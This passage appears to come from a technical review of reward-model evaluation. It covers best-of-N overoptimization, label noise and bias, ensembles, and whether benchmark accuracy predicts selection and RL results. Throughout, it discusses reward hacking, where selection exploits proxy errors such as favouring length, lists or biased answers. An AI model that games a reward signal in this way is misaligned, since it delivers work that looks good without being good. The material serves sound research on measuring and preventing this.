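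These reward models rank Python programs with about chance accuracy, or worse, so their failure isn't limited to the top-scoring candidates. Measuring their accuracy on this task would have revealed the problem, but a good average over several tasks could have hidden it.

With the four models that did harm from the start, best-of-N did worse on average than a random choice. That can't happen if a reward model's errors are independent of quality, because better answers then always have a better chance of winning. These models must therefore have given systematically higher scores to some kinds of wrong program. The wrong programs among the top four were on average about 13% longer than other wrong ones. They more often had valid syntax, documentation for the main function and some explanation around the code, and they less often included examples or tests. They looked polished, but the comparison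 doesn't establish that this raised their scores.

The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. When Llama 3 8B wrote them, the top four by Eurus 7B's scores were correct 13 points more often than average, but when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the top four were correct 13 points less often. All the other failing reward models also did better than average on some language models' programs and worse on others'. A developer therefore can't label a reward model safe or unsafe for code without specifying which language model's programs it will score.

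### A robot that selects among simulated actions

Best-of-N can select actions as well as text. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, studied a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The network proposes N short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicts what each would do. The system carries out the sequence with the best combined score for safety and progress, then repeats the process. An episode can include 40 such choices, so errors have many chances to affect the outcome.

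The robot was simulated, so Khattar and colleagues could add errors only to the predictions. In one condition, they shifted the predicted positions of objects by random amounts, typically 10 centimetres. In two others, the predicted arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran each of 60 combinations of task and difficulty ten times.

Without selection, the robot completed the task safely in 43.8% of episodes. Selecting among 75 candidates raised this to 49.8% with an accurate simulator and to 47.0% with a faulty one, averaged over the three kinds of error. The faulty simulator therefore gave about half the accurate one's gain in safe completion. It gave a much smaller share of the reduction in safety violations, which fell from 10.3% of episodes to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for the accurate simulator.

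Success fell sharply on some tasks at higher N. When the robot had to hand over a soda can and the simulator misjudged positions, it succeeded in five of ten attempts at N = 5 but only one of ten at N = 75. This drop may partly be luck, because the sample is small and Khattar and colleagues picked out the task because it showed the effect. A group of tasks near simulated human hands gives somewhat better evidence, with 50 episodes at each N. Safe completion on those tasks fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75.

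Another analysis used saved sets of 75 candidate actions. A cautious rule selected the action with the most progress among those the simulator predicted to be safe. The selected action was actually unsafe 95 times when the rule was limited to the first 5 candidates, and 161 times when it was applied to all 75. Part of this increase may come from situations in which none of the first 5 candidates looked safe, because the count leaves those out. But the increase fits the general pattern that a longer search finds more candidates whose scores overstate their quality.

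There was also a sign that N = 75 was too much selection, even where results had improved overall. Khattar and colleagues tried choosing randomly among the 75 candidates, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. With an over-responsive arm, the best of four settings raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. The true improvement is probably a little smaller, because picking the best of four results tends to overstate it.

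### How common downturns are

When a reward model is working properly and chooses among up to a few hundred candidates on problems with checkable answers, true quality usually levels off, and a clear decline is uncommon. Extra candidates only waste computing power once quality has levelled off, but they make the answers worse if it has started to decline.

Downturns also occur outside code and unusual input. Yu and colleagues (at N = 512) and Huang and colleagues saw them on grade-school maths. How often a developer will see a downturn therefore depends heavily on the reward model and on how large N gets.

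In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality usually declined eventually, for several possible reasons. Many of their proxies were tiny by current standards, and they tested up to 60,000 candidates. They also used open-ended instructions, where an answer can go wrong in more ways than a maths solution can. Evidence on open-ended tasks still comes mostly from gold reward models, since checking thousands of answers by hand is too expensive. It is therefore hard to tell whether downturns are really more common on these tasks or only appear so because of gold reward models and weak proxies.

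The count of 65 combinations is also limited by its pools of only 32 answers. Only 28% of such pools can be expected to contain an answer from the top 1% of a reward model's scores, the range that supplies most of the winners at N = 256.

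## How label noise affects measured accuracy and the highest scores

Experiments with a gold reward model usually label the answer with the higher gold score as the better one in every pair. Real labels are less reliable. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected published estimates of how often they are wrong. The estimates ranged from 19% to 37% for crowd workers, and labels from language models and reward models were about as noisy.

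Wrong labels in a test set distort a reward model's measured accuracy without changing the model, whereas those in the training set change its scores and so can change which of 256 answers scores highest.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose a fraction e of the test labels are wrong, and which ones are wrong has nothing to do with which pairs the reward model misranks. The reward model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

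measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

At e = 0.25, a reward model with a true accuracy of 80% has a measured accuracy of 65%, one with 90% has 70%, and a perfect one has 75%. The measured difference in accuracy between any two reward models is half the true difference.

A flip rate of 25% is realistic but on the high side. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%. If two annotators each err independently at rate e, they agree on a fraction 1 − 2e(1 − e) of pairs, so this range corresponds to flip rates between about 15% and 28%.

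The formula can also convert measured accuracy to true accuracy, but the result depends heavily on e. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports an average measured accuracy of 69.2% for a group of reward models on human comparisons of chatbot answers. That would mean a true accuracy of 82% if 20% of the labels were wrong, 88% if 25% were wrong, and 98% if 30% were wrong.

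Noise also raises the number of test pairs needed to tell two reward models apart. When the two models rank a pair differently, the label agrees with exactly one of them. Random flips change which one gets the credit, but not how often the models differ. If they differ on a share s of pairs and their true accuracies are d apart, then for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level,

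pairs needed ≈ 7.85 × s / ((1 − 2e) × d)²

The table assumes that the two models differ on 15% of pairs.

| Flip rate | Measured accuracy for true 80% and 82% | Pairs needed, 80% against 82% | Pairs needed, 80% against 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 and 82.0 | 2,900 | 120 |
| 10% | 74.0 and 75.6 | 4,600 | 180 |
| 25% | 65.0 and 66.0 | 11,800 | 470 |
| 40% | 56.0 and 56.4 | 73,600 | 2,900 |

The test set of HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human comparisons from Anthropic, has 8,552 pairs. If a quarter of its labels were wrong, that would be enough pairs to distinguish a reward model with 80% true accuracy from one with 90%, but too few to distinguish 80% from 82% reliably.

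Random flips preserve the expected order of the reward models, but systematic errors can reverse it. Suppose the labels are wrong on 15% of pairs, each time because the labellers chose the longer answer. A reward model that makes all the same mistakes, and is wrong on another 5% of pairs, has a true accuracy of 80% but a measured accuracy of 95%. A perfect reward model would have a measured accuracy of 85%.

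Random errors can also hide a reward model's improvement on close pairs if they are concentrated there. For example, a test set might be half clear pairs, with 5% of labels wrong, and half close pairs, with 45% wrong. If the model's true accuracy on the clear pairs rises by 10 points, its measured accuracy on the whole set rises by 4.5 points. The same improvement on the close pairs adds only half a point, although best-of-256 mostly requires telling good answers apart.

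### How random flips compress the scores

If one answer in a training pair is definitely better and labellers err at rate e, the better answer gets the label with probability 1 − e. However large the difference in quality, the labels never support log-odds above

log((1 − e)/e)

which is 2.2 for e = 0.1 and 1.1 for e = 0.25. Without errors there would be no limit. Bradley-Terry scores are log-odds, so the cap squeezes them together. (It doesn't apply strictly to every score difference, because differences have to add up. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and a quarter of all labels are wrong, the best fit puts A about 0.76 above B and 1.51 above C.)

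Label noise shrinks differences most among the best answers, which matter most in heavy selection. Suppose careful annotators would prefer answer A to a typical answer 95% of the time, and answer B 99% of the time. B's log-odds of beating the typical answer are 1.65 higher than A's. If a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random, the win rates fall to 72.5% and 74.5%, and the difference in log-odds shrinks to 0.10. Comparing A and B directly would preserve more of the difference, but pairs drawn at random rarely contain two excellent answers.

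Compressing the scores does not alone harm best-of-N, which uses only their order. If a fraction e of labels is flipped at random, a true preference probability q becomes e + (1 − 2e)q. This still increases with q as long as e is below one half, so the order stays the same. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows more generally that a model fitted to match the order in noisy labels also matches the true order with high probability.

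Training data are limited, however. At the reliability used in the table, distinguishing a 95% win rate from a 99% one takes about 280 comparisons per answer, while distinguishing 72.5% from 74.5% takes about 7,600. A reward model generalizes from features that many answers share instead of estimating each answer separately, but it has the same difficulty learning which features separate excellent answers from good ones. When there are too few labels to learn this, chance partly determines how the model ranks the top answers.

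*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that one kind of label noise averages out as the data grows. In its model, annotators compare every pair in a set of answers once, and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so errors are most common on close pairs. An answer's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. As the set grows, the expected quality gap between the top-scoring answer and the best one goes to zero. But the proof is no guide to practical amounts of data, because when the noise is on the same scale as the spread of quality, its bound on the gap falls below one standard deviation only beyond about 10^35 answers. The actual gap may be far smaller.

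### Close pairs attract the most errors

Annotators presumably find it harder to choose between two excellent answers than between a good one and a bad one. For a rough estimate of how much harder, suppose quality is normally distributed and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula, choosing wrongly on 25% of random pairs. Two answers from the top 1% would typically differ in quality by less than a third as much as two random answers, and annotators would choose wrongly between them about 41% of the time.

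Some indirect evidence supports this pattern. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes disagreement as highest on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of training pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse, and that flipping their labels improved it, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong. Neither finding is specific to close pairs of very good answers, so the 41% is still a calculated figure rather than a measured one.

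Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF and explained some of their choices. In 200 trials, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had picked. In 91% of these trials, they did not object. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, though it doesn't prove that the original choices were wrong.

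Errors on close pairs also seem to do more damage in training. When Wu flipped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score margins, a reward model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. Flipping 30% of labels at random changed 20% of the rankings, and flipping the 30% with the largest margins changed 23%. However, Wu flipped every label in the targeted group, so the model learned from consistently reversed labels. Annotators who guess on close pairs would probably do less harm.

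### Accuracy hardly registers moderate training noise

Wu's main experiment randomly flipped varying shares of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and left the test labels unchanged. With 10% of the training labels flipped, pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the reward model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the one trained on the original labels. Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure, and some were probably ordinary variation between training runs.

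The average score margin between the chosen and rejected answers was far more sensitive to label flips than accuracy was. It halved when 16% of labels were flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were flipped for one with 2 billion. Wu treats the shrinking margin as a loss of signal that accuracy doesn't capture. But smaller margins matter for best-of-N only if the ranking also changes, and the cap on log-odds would shrink them even if the ranking stayed the same.

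*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar stability with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench was roughly 80%, close to the noise-free result, when a quarter of the training labels were random, and 75.7% when half were. Random labels can be correct by chance, so randomizing a share of the labels adds less noise than flipping the same share.

For the language model that developers ultimately want to improve, the damage from noise grows faster as the noise rate rises. Gao, Alon and Metzler labelled pairs of summaries and chatbot answers with an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model and then corrupted the labels in three ways:

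- They flipped labels at a fixed rate.
- They made errors more likely on close pairs, following the Bradley-Terry formula.
- They added normally distributed noise to the gold scores before comparing them.

They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against the original model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half the time.

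This acceleration makes sense because, on close pairs, a label with error rate e carries about (1 − 2e)² as much information as a clean one. Raising the error rate from zero to 10% reduces each label's information to 64% of a clean label's. Raising it from 30% to 40% reduces it from 16% to 4%, a fourfold loss.

The type of noise made no significant difference at a given rate, but it determined whether filtering helped. Gao, Alon and Metzler dropped pairs with close gold scores. Keeping only pairs with at least 80% confidence removed more than half of the data but still improved results for the two kinds of noise that depended on quality. It did not help against flips at a fixed rate, which are just as common on clear pairs. A developer without gold scores would have to estimate confidence and would probably gain less. Filtering also removes comparisons between equally good answers, which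 could hurt a reward model meant for heavy selection, but these experiments did not include best-of-N.

### Random noise under heavy selection

Wu ran best-of-N with up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, using the reward model trained on the original labels as the gold standard. The gain from selection shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. The noisy models' highest scores still rose with N, as the average maximum of a set of scores always does when the set grows. An ordinary accuracy test would have caught the failure at 50% flips, because accuracy was already at chance.

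Aouad and colleagues used many more answers, up to 8,192 for each of 128 prompts. A 70-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied up to 300,000 training labels. These were either exact or drawn at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, but tested noisy labels only on the two smaller sizes. For each proxy, they found the N that gave the highest true quality and recorded the gain at that N.

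With both exact and noisy labels, the peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99% of the variation between training sets with exact labels and 95% with noisy ones. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the looser fit means the noise needs more data to average out. A formula with log M fitted about as well, and slightly better for that proxy's noisy labels, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root. Because these fits use only the best N for each proxy, they don't measure how steeply quality falls beyond the peak.

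Coste and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. Their gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in one of two conditions the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. Most of their proxy reward models had 44 million parameters. They then used the proxies to select among up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

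With exact labels, they found overoptimization hard to observe in this range. It became visible with 25% label noise, so they used noisy labels in several experiments. Random noise can therefore make further selection start to hurt sooner. Since true quality fell as selection increased, the proxies' errors can't have been normal with equal spread, even though the label noise was random.

Khalaf and colleagues repeated the setup with 10,000 to 80,000 training pairs and 12,600 answers per prompt. In some runs with 25% noise, true quality also rose and then fell. In the worst case they describe, selecting more heavily on the proxy always lowers true quality, so the best policy is not to select at all.

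Small differences in validation loss did not predict which proxies would overoptimize. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same exact labels with different random seeds. The one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The earlier evidence that validation loss predicts results at N = 1,000 came from proxies that differed widely in size and training data. Together, these findings suggest that validation loss can separate good proxies from poor ones but can't distinguish between proxies of similar quality.

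### What ensembles changed

If random noise causes reward models to make different mistakes, combining several models should cancel some of those mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same labels with different seeds, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An answer that one proxy wildly overrates can still be selected by its average score, but is unlikely to be selected by its lowest.

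With exact labels, all three methods improved true quality at the largest N by up to about 30% over a single proxy. With 25% noise, they improved it by up to about 75%. Averaging still led to overoptimization under noise, but the other two methods, which are more cautious, did not.

Noise raised the ensemble's win rate much less than the jump from 30% to 75% might suggest. With the disagreement penalty, the ensemble's chosen answer beat a single proxy's choice on 57.2% of prompts with exact labels and on 58.2% with noisy ones. The same gain is also a larger percentage improvement when the single proxy achieves less. The benefit was greater for proxies with 1.3 billion parameters, where the same ensemble method won on 73.8% of prompts under noise.

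An ensemble helps less when its members share more of their error. Under the normal-error assumptions, selecting with a reward model that has 70% accuracy raises quality by 1.7 standard deviations at N = 256. Averaging five such models with independent errors would increase the gain to 2.4. If half of each model's error variance is common to all five, the gain is only 1.9, and adding more models cannot raise it much above 2.0.

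Eisenstein and colleagues examined shared errors in reward models trained on human labels. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five random seeds for the initial training on general text and five for the training on preferences. The 25 models were almost equally accurate. On summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different initial training gave their highest scores to different answers, out of 16, more than half the time. Those answers could be equally good, but each model also scored its own top answers considerably higher than models with different initial training did, a sign that its choices partly reflected its own errors.

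Ensembles of models with different initial training were the most effective. In best-of-N on summaries, a single reward model's choices beat the original language model's answers 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their initial training reached 87.3%, and one whose members didn't reached 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, which may have inflated all three win rates. A separate language model that wasn't trained on the preference data also favoured the ensembles.

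Some errors remained because every member of the ensemble made them. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble trained for helpfulness, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble was trained on general quality, and became shorter and less likely to include numbers when it was trained for factual consistency. Eisenstein and colleagues measured these changes under reinforcement learning, which moves a language model much further from its original behavior than their best-of-N runs with at most 64 answers. But best-of-N can favor the same features if just one candidate has them. If 8% of a model's answers are lists, 16 samples include at least one list 74% of the time, and 64 samples almost always do.

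Labeller bias may not be the whole explanation. Lists were about equally common among the preferred and the rejected answers, so the labels did not obviously favour them. The reward models all seem to have wrongly learned to favour lists from data in which that bias was weak or absent.

### Biased labels

When labellers favour length, confidence or a certain style, a reward model learns that preference as if it were part of quality. More labels from the same people then make the model learn the bias more precisely instead of averaging it out.

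Suppose two reward models have 75% accuracy, with normally distributed errors as large as the variation in quality. One model's errors are random, and the other's come from adding points for length, which is unrelated to quality. When each model picks the highest-scoring of 256 answers, its picks are 2.0 standard deviations better than average, but the second model's picks are also 2.0 standard deviations longer than average. Averaging the scores of five retrained copies would raise the first model's gain in quality to 2.6 standard deviations, assuming its errors change with each retraining, but would leave the second model's at 2.0.

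In this example, quality doesn't fall as N grows, and at any N the bias reduces quality no more than random error of the same size would. True quality falls only if the favoured trait becomes harmful in large amounts, such as when answers become too long to use, or if the trait has a heavy-tailed distribution.

Two studies of biased reward models are qualitatively consistent with this account. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that adding less than 1% of biased data gave a reward model a strong preference for certain formats, which best-of-N then exploited. With so few biased pairs, overall accuracy might barely change. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that three reward models designed to resist reward hacking all scored biased answers higher than unbiased ones. As N grew, the share of biased answers and the win rate both rose, so a developer who tracked only the win rate would have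 seen steady improvement.

Random and systematic noise are also harder to separate than the theory suggests, because random flips can strengthen an existing bias. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped at random. A network can detect length easily but needs more examples to learn accuracy or relevance, so noise probably weakens the subtler signals first.

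None of these studies flipped the same share of labels at random for one reward model and in favour of longer answers for another, then measured the true quality of the answers each model picked from hundreds of candidates. That comparison would settle how much the type of noise matters under heavy selection. Coste and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used enough candidates but only random noise. The claim that systematic noise does more lasting damage at large N rests mainly on theory and on the behaviour of models after reinforcement learning.

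## How well accuracy predicts results across real reward models

Two reward models with equal accuracy can give very different results under heavy selection. Several teams have studied how well accuracy predicts results in practice by measuring the accuracy of a group of reward models, using each one to improve a language model, and correlating accuracy with the improved model's performance. For pairwise accuracy, the correlations range from below zero to above 0.9. Much of that spread comes from the choice of test pairs, whether the team used best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and how much the reward models differed from one another.

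### Ten reward models that took turns as the gold standard

Wen and colleagues calculated the rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N from 90 pairs of proxy and gold models, using each of their ten reward models as the gold standard for the other nine. They set N to 1,280. They measured success by dividing the gain in gold score from selecting with the proxy by the gain from selecting on the gold score itself, so 1 is perfect selection and 0 is no better than a random answer.

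When they replaced best-of-N with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the rank correlation fell to 0.61. They call the relation between accuracy and results weak, which seems harsh for best-of-N. They also recorded where the most accurate proxy's result ranked among the nine, scoring 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. A random pick would average 0.31. The most accurate proxy averaged 0.63 with best-of-N and 0.52 with PPO, so choosing by accuracy was far better than guessing but often missed the best option.

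The same experiment contains evidence that accuracy doesn't determine the result. If two reward models agree on 80% of pairs, the accuracy is 80% whichever one is the gold standard. With normally distributed errors, the relative gain from best-of-N would also be the same in both directions, because it equals the correlation between their scores. However, the measured gains show no obvious symmetry between the two directions.

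Wen and colleagues also directly tested the normal-error prediction that accuracy determines what share of the proxy's gain is real, and found clear outliers when they plotted the two. The results depended on the choice of gold standard too. Gold scores hardly fell as N grew when the gold standard was the model trained on unflipped labels, but they fell noticeably for nearly all proxies when it was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, even at similar levels of accuracy.

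Testing on more answers per prompt helped only a little. Accuracy's rank correlation with best-of-N results was 0.635 with two newly sampled answers per prompt and 0.656 with five, which make ten pairs. Most other measures computed from the same five answers, such as the rank correlation within each prompt, reached between 0.65 and 0.68. Redrawing the test answers typically changed the two-answer correlation by about 0.04, which is as large as the improvement. The best-of-5 result on those answers predicted the best-of-1,280 result no better than the other measures did, with a correlation of 0.666.

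One of Wen and colleagues' findings seems to contradict the idea that the top answers matter most. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results best when the test pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one, whereas for PPO the most predictive pairs compared a top answer with a middling one. They suggest the difference arises because best-of-N optimizes less intensely. But at N = 1,280 the winners come from roughly the top thousandth of the scores, so that explanation is not very convincing. Their ten reward models differed mainly in how noisy the training labels were, and pairs of moderate difficulty may measure that noise most cleanly. The result could be different for reward models with other kinds of flaws.

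### Sixteen tests of the same reward models

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) scored each of 14 publicly available reward models on 16 different tests, all built from the same 500 competition maths problems. Nine of the models give one score to a whole answer, and five score each step of a solution.

They wanted to know which tests predict what they call the degree of overoptimization, γ. For values of N up to 1,024, they let the reward model select an answer and recorded its true quality, either with a gold reward model or by checking the final answer. They then fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to the results, which gives a curve g(x), where x is the square root of the KL divergence. A second curve, f(x), describes the true quality when the gold standard itself does the selecting. The measure is the area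 between the two curves as a share of the area under the gold one:

γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx, with x running from 0 to about 2.4, its value at N = 1,024

A reward model that selects as well as the gold standard has γ = 0, and one that never improves on a random answer has γ = 1. With checked answers as the gold standard and a maths-trained 7-billion-parameter language model, γ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 across the 14 reward models.

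The name is a little misleading, because a reward model whose results climb slowly and never fall also gets a high γ. In practice γ measures how much of the possible gain the reward model misses. It is almost interchangeable with the plain result of best-of-64. Across the 14 reward models, the published figures for the two have a squared correlation, r², of 0.99. (An r² of 1 means that a straight line relates two quantities exactly, and 0 means that a straight line is no help at all.)

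The table gives r² between γ and five of the tests, for two language models.

| Right answers in the test | Wrong answers in the test | What counts as success | r², MetaMath-Mistral 7B | r², Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | From GPT-4 before RLHF | Right outscores wrong | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | From GPT-4 before RLHF | Right outscores wrong | 0.18 | 0.12 |
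| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from varied models | Right outscores wrong | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models | Average over all nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models | Every right answer outscores every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The test in the first row, the maths part of the original RewardBench, predicts essentially nothing about how well a reward model selects answers. ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model, scored 98.7% on it, while ReasonEval, which scores maths solutions step by step, scored 14.8%. When each selected from 64 answers generated by the maths-trained model, ArmoRM got 37.8% of the problems right and ReasonEval got 37.0%.

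Length is part of the explanation. The human solutions average 219 tokens because people skip steps, while machine-written solutions average 407. A reward model that favours short answers can therefore score very well without being able to tell correct maths from incorrect. A 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project scored 95.1% on the RewardBench pairs. After GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step, the reward model's score dropped to 20.2%. It also performed worst of the 14 reward models at best-of-64.

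Variety among the wrong answers also mattered. When Kim and colleagues compared one right answer with one wrong answer from GPT-4o written in three styles, r² was 0.21. When the three wrong answers came from different models, it was 0.92.

These results are often more favourable to accuracy than they first look. The test in the fourth row is ordinary pairwise accuracy, averaged over nine pairs per problem, and its r² is 0.89. The stricter criterion in the last row raises r² by only 0.05, and 14 reward models are too few to establish a difference that small. Nearly all of the improvement from an r² of 0.03 came from better test answers. Wen and colleagues saw no such effect when they changed the source of the answers, probably because their reward models were closely related. If all ten shared a bias towards short answers, it would not have changed their ranking.

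Kim and colleagues caution against choosing whichever test correlates best with γ. One test had an r² near 0.9 with γ but 0.74 with PPO results, while another had an r² of more than 0.83 with PPO results. They see this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmarks, and recommend using γ to check a test instead of making it the goal. The advice is sensible, but the evidence is thin because it comes from ten reward models whose PPO results ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2%. On 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, although some of that error cancels when models are compared because they all faced the same problems. The best-of-64 results ranged from 26.2% to 56.2%, so there was far more variation for a test to predict.

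The findings also held in programming, where Kim and colleagues compared nine reward models using best-of-16. Their test, which used three right and three wrong answers from varied models, predicted results better than two existing benchmarks did. On safety, its rank correlation with results was above 0.6, but the linear relation was not statistically significant.

### Two benchmarks built to predict results

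For most prompts in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues replace the single pair with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model succeeds only if it scores the right answer highest. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If a reward model scores the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it will score the right answer highest 73% of the time. The format, rather than harder questions, may therefore explain part of the 20-point drop in scores from the original benchmark.

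Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation between benchmark scores and later results for best-of-N. For PPO, they call the scores a helpful signal, but results could be much worse than the scores suggested if the reward model and the language model came from different model families. They advise against simply choosing the top model on the leaderboard for reinforcement learning.

Like RMGAP's fixed lists of answers, the best-of-4 format only loosely resembles best-of-N. Its answers come from 20 language models and some human writers, and for some categories Malik and colleagues told a language model to make subtle mistakes or go off topic.

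Frick and colleagues, who introduced the PPE dataset in 2024, tested which offline measures track results after training. They trained language models on preferences from different reward models, then collected people's votes on the resulting answers. Among the measures based on human preferences, pairwise accuracy predicted the votes best, ahead of measures of how well a reward model ranks whole language models. For problems with checkable answers, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve were the most useful.

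That is good evidence that accuracy predicts results, and it comes from people's judgements rather than a gold reward model. But it concerns fairly gentle optimization. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that training was by direct preference optimization on a fixed set of answers. The language models could not search for new answers that a reward model overrates.

### Why reinforcement learning needs more than the right order

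Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO, also use the gaps between them. A language model assigns each answer a logit, a number that it converts into a probability. In a simplified model where every answer has its own adjustable logit, each training step changes the logit in proportion to

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

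Suppose a language model gives three answers equal probability. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 0.1 and 2. Both rank the answers the same way, so best-of-N picks the same answer with either. With the first reward model, training initially leaves the middle answer's probability unchanged, because its score equals the average. With the second, the average is 0.7, so training lowers the middle answer's probability almost as much as the worst one's.

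If all the scores lie close together, every push is small and the language model barely learns. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the average score for its prompt, calculated over the language model's own answers. They prove that the training time needed to raise quality by a given amount grows at least as fast as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

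Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that gets almost every pair wrong, provided the inaccurate one scores one good answer much higher than everything else.

One experiment used six reward models to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with ArmoRM as the gold standard. The rewards were first put on a common scale so that differences in variance wouldn't just reflect differences in units. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. A simple average of variance and accuracy (measured on both the model's own answers and the dataset's) had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain.

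The negative correlation needs some context. One of the six reward models was artificial. Razin and colleagues made it by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order, so it had perfect accuracy and very low variance. The other five had learned from preference pairs in the usual way, with different shares of the pairs coming from the language model itself:

| Share of training pairs from the language model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
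|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Among these five, variance and accuracy on the language model's own answers give the same ranking, while accuracy on the dataset's answers gives nearly the reverse. So for normally trained reward models, measuring accuracy on the dataset's answers instead of the language model's own was a bigger problem than ignoring variance.

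Accuracy also matters more the longer training goes on. In the early passes, one proxy reward model improved the language model faster than the gold reward did. With more training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies than under the gold reward, and could start to fall. A second experiment used four public reward models. The one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score for every language model, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't improve to match. The best reward model depended on the language model.

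Low variance alone does not hurt best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. A weak correlation between accuracy and reinforcement learning results is therefore poor evidence that accuracy fails to predict best-of-N results.

### Ranking errors that do no harm

Some reward model errors can even speed up reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt with one excellent answer worth 1, one mediocre answer worth 0.8, and many bad answers worth −1. If the language model initially gives the mediocre answer much more often than the excellent one, training with the true values first concentrates almost all the probability on the mediocre answer. This shrinks the gradient towards zero, so learning nearly stops. If the reward model instead gives the mediocre answer a score of −1, training moves straight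 to the excellent one. That reward model would lose pairwise accuracy for failing to rank the mediocre answer above the bad ones.

They used this theory to design a "harm-aware" accuracy. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as a mistake if the rejected answer scores below the language model's average for the prompt, since training will usually make such an answer less likely anyway. For example, if the average score is 1.0, the preferred answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one scores 0.5, only ordinary accuracy counts the ranking as a mistake.

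Shang and colleagues trained four language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, using each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. They say that evaluating reward models reliably is still an unsolved problem, and suggest this is because rankings contain only coarse information about true quality and because benchmarks often don't cover the relevant prompts and answers. Consistent with the second reason, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted results much less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

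The idea behind harm-aware accuracy also makes sense for best-of-256, which almost never selects low-scoring answers. But the experiments covered only reinforcement learning, so how well the measure predicts best-of-256 results is unknown.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

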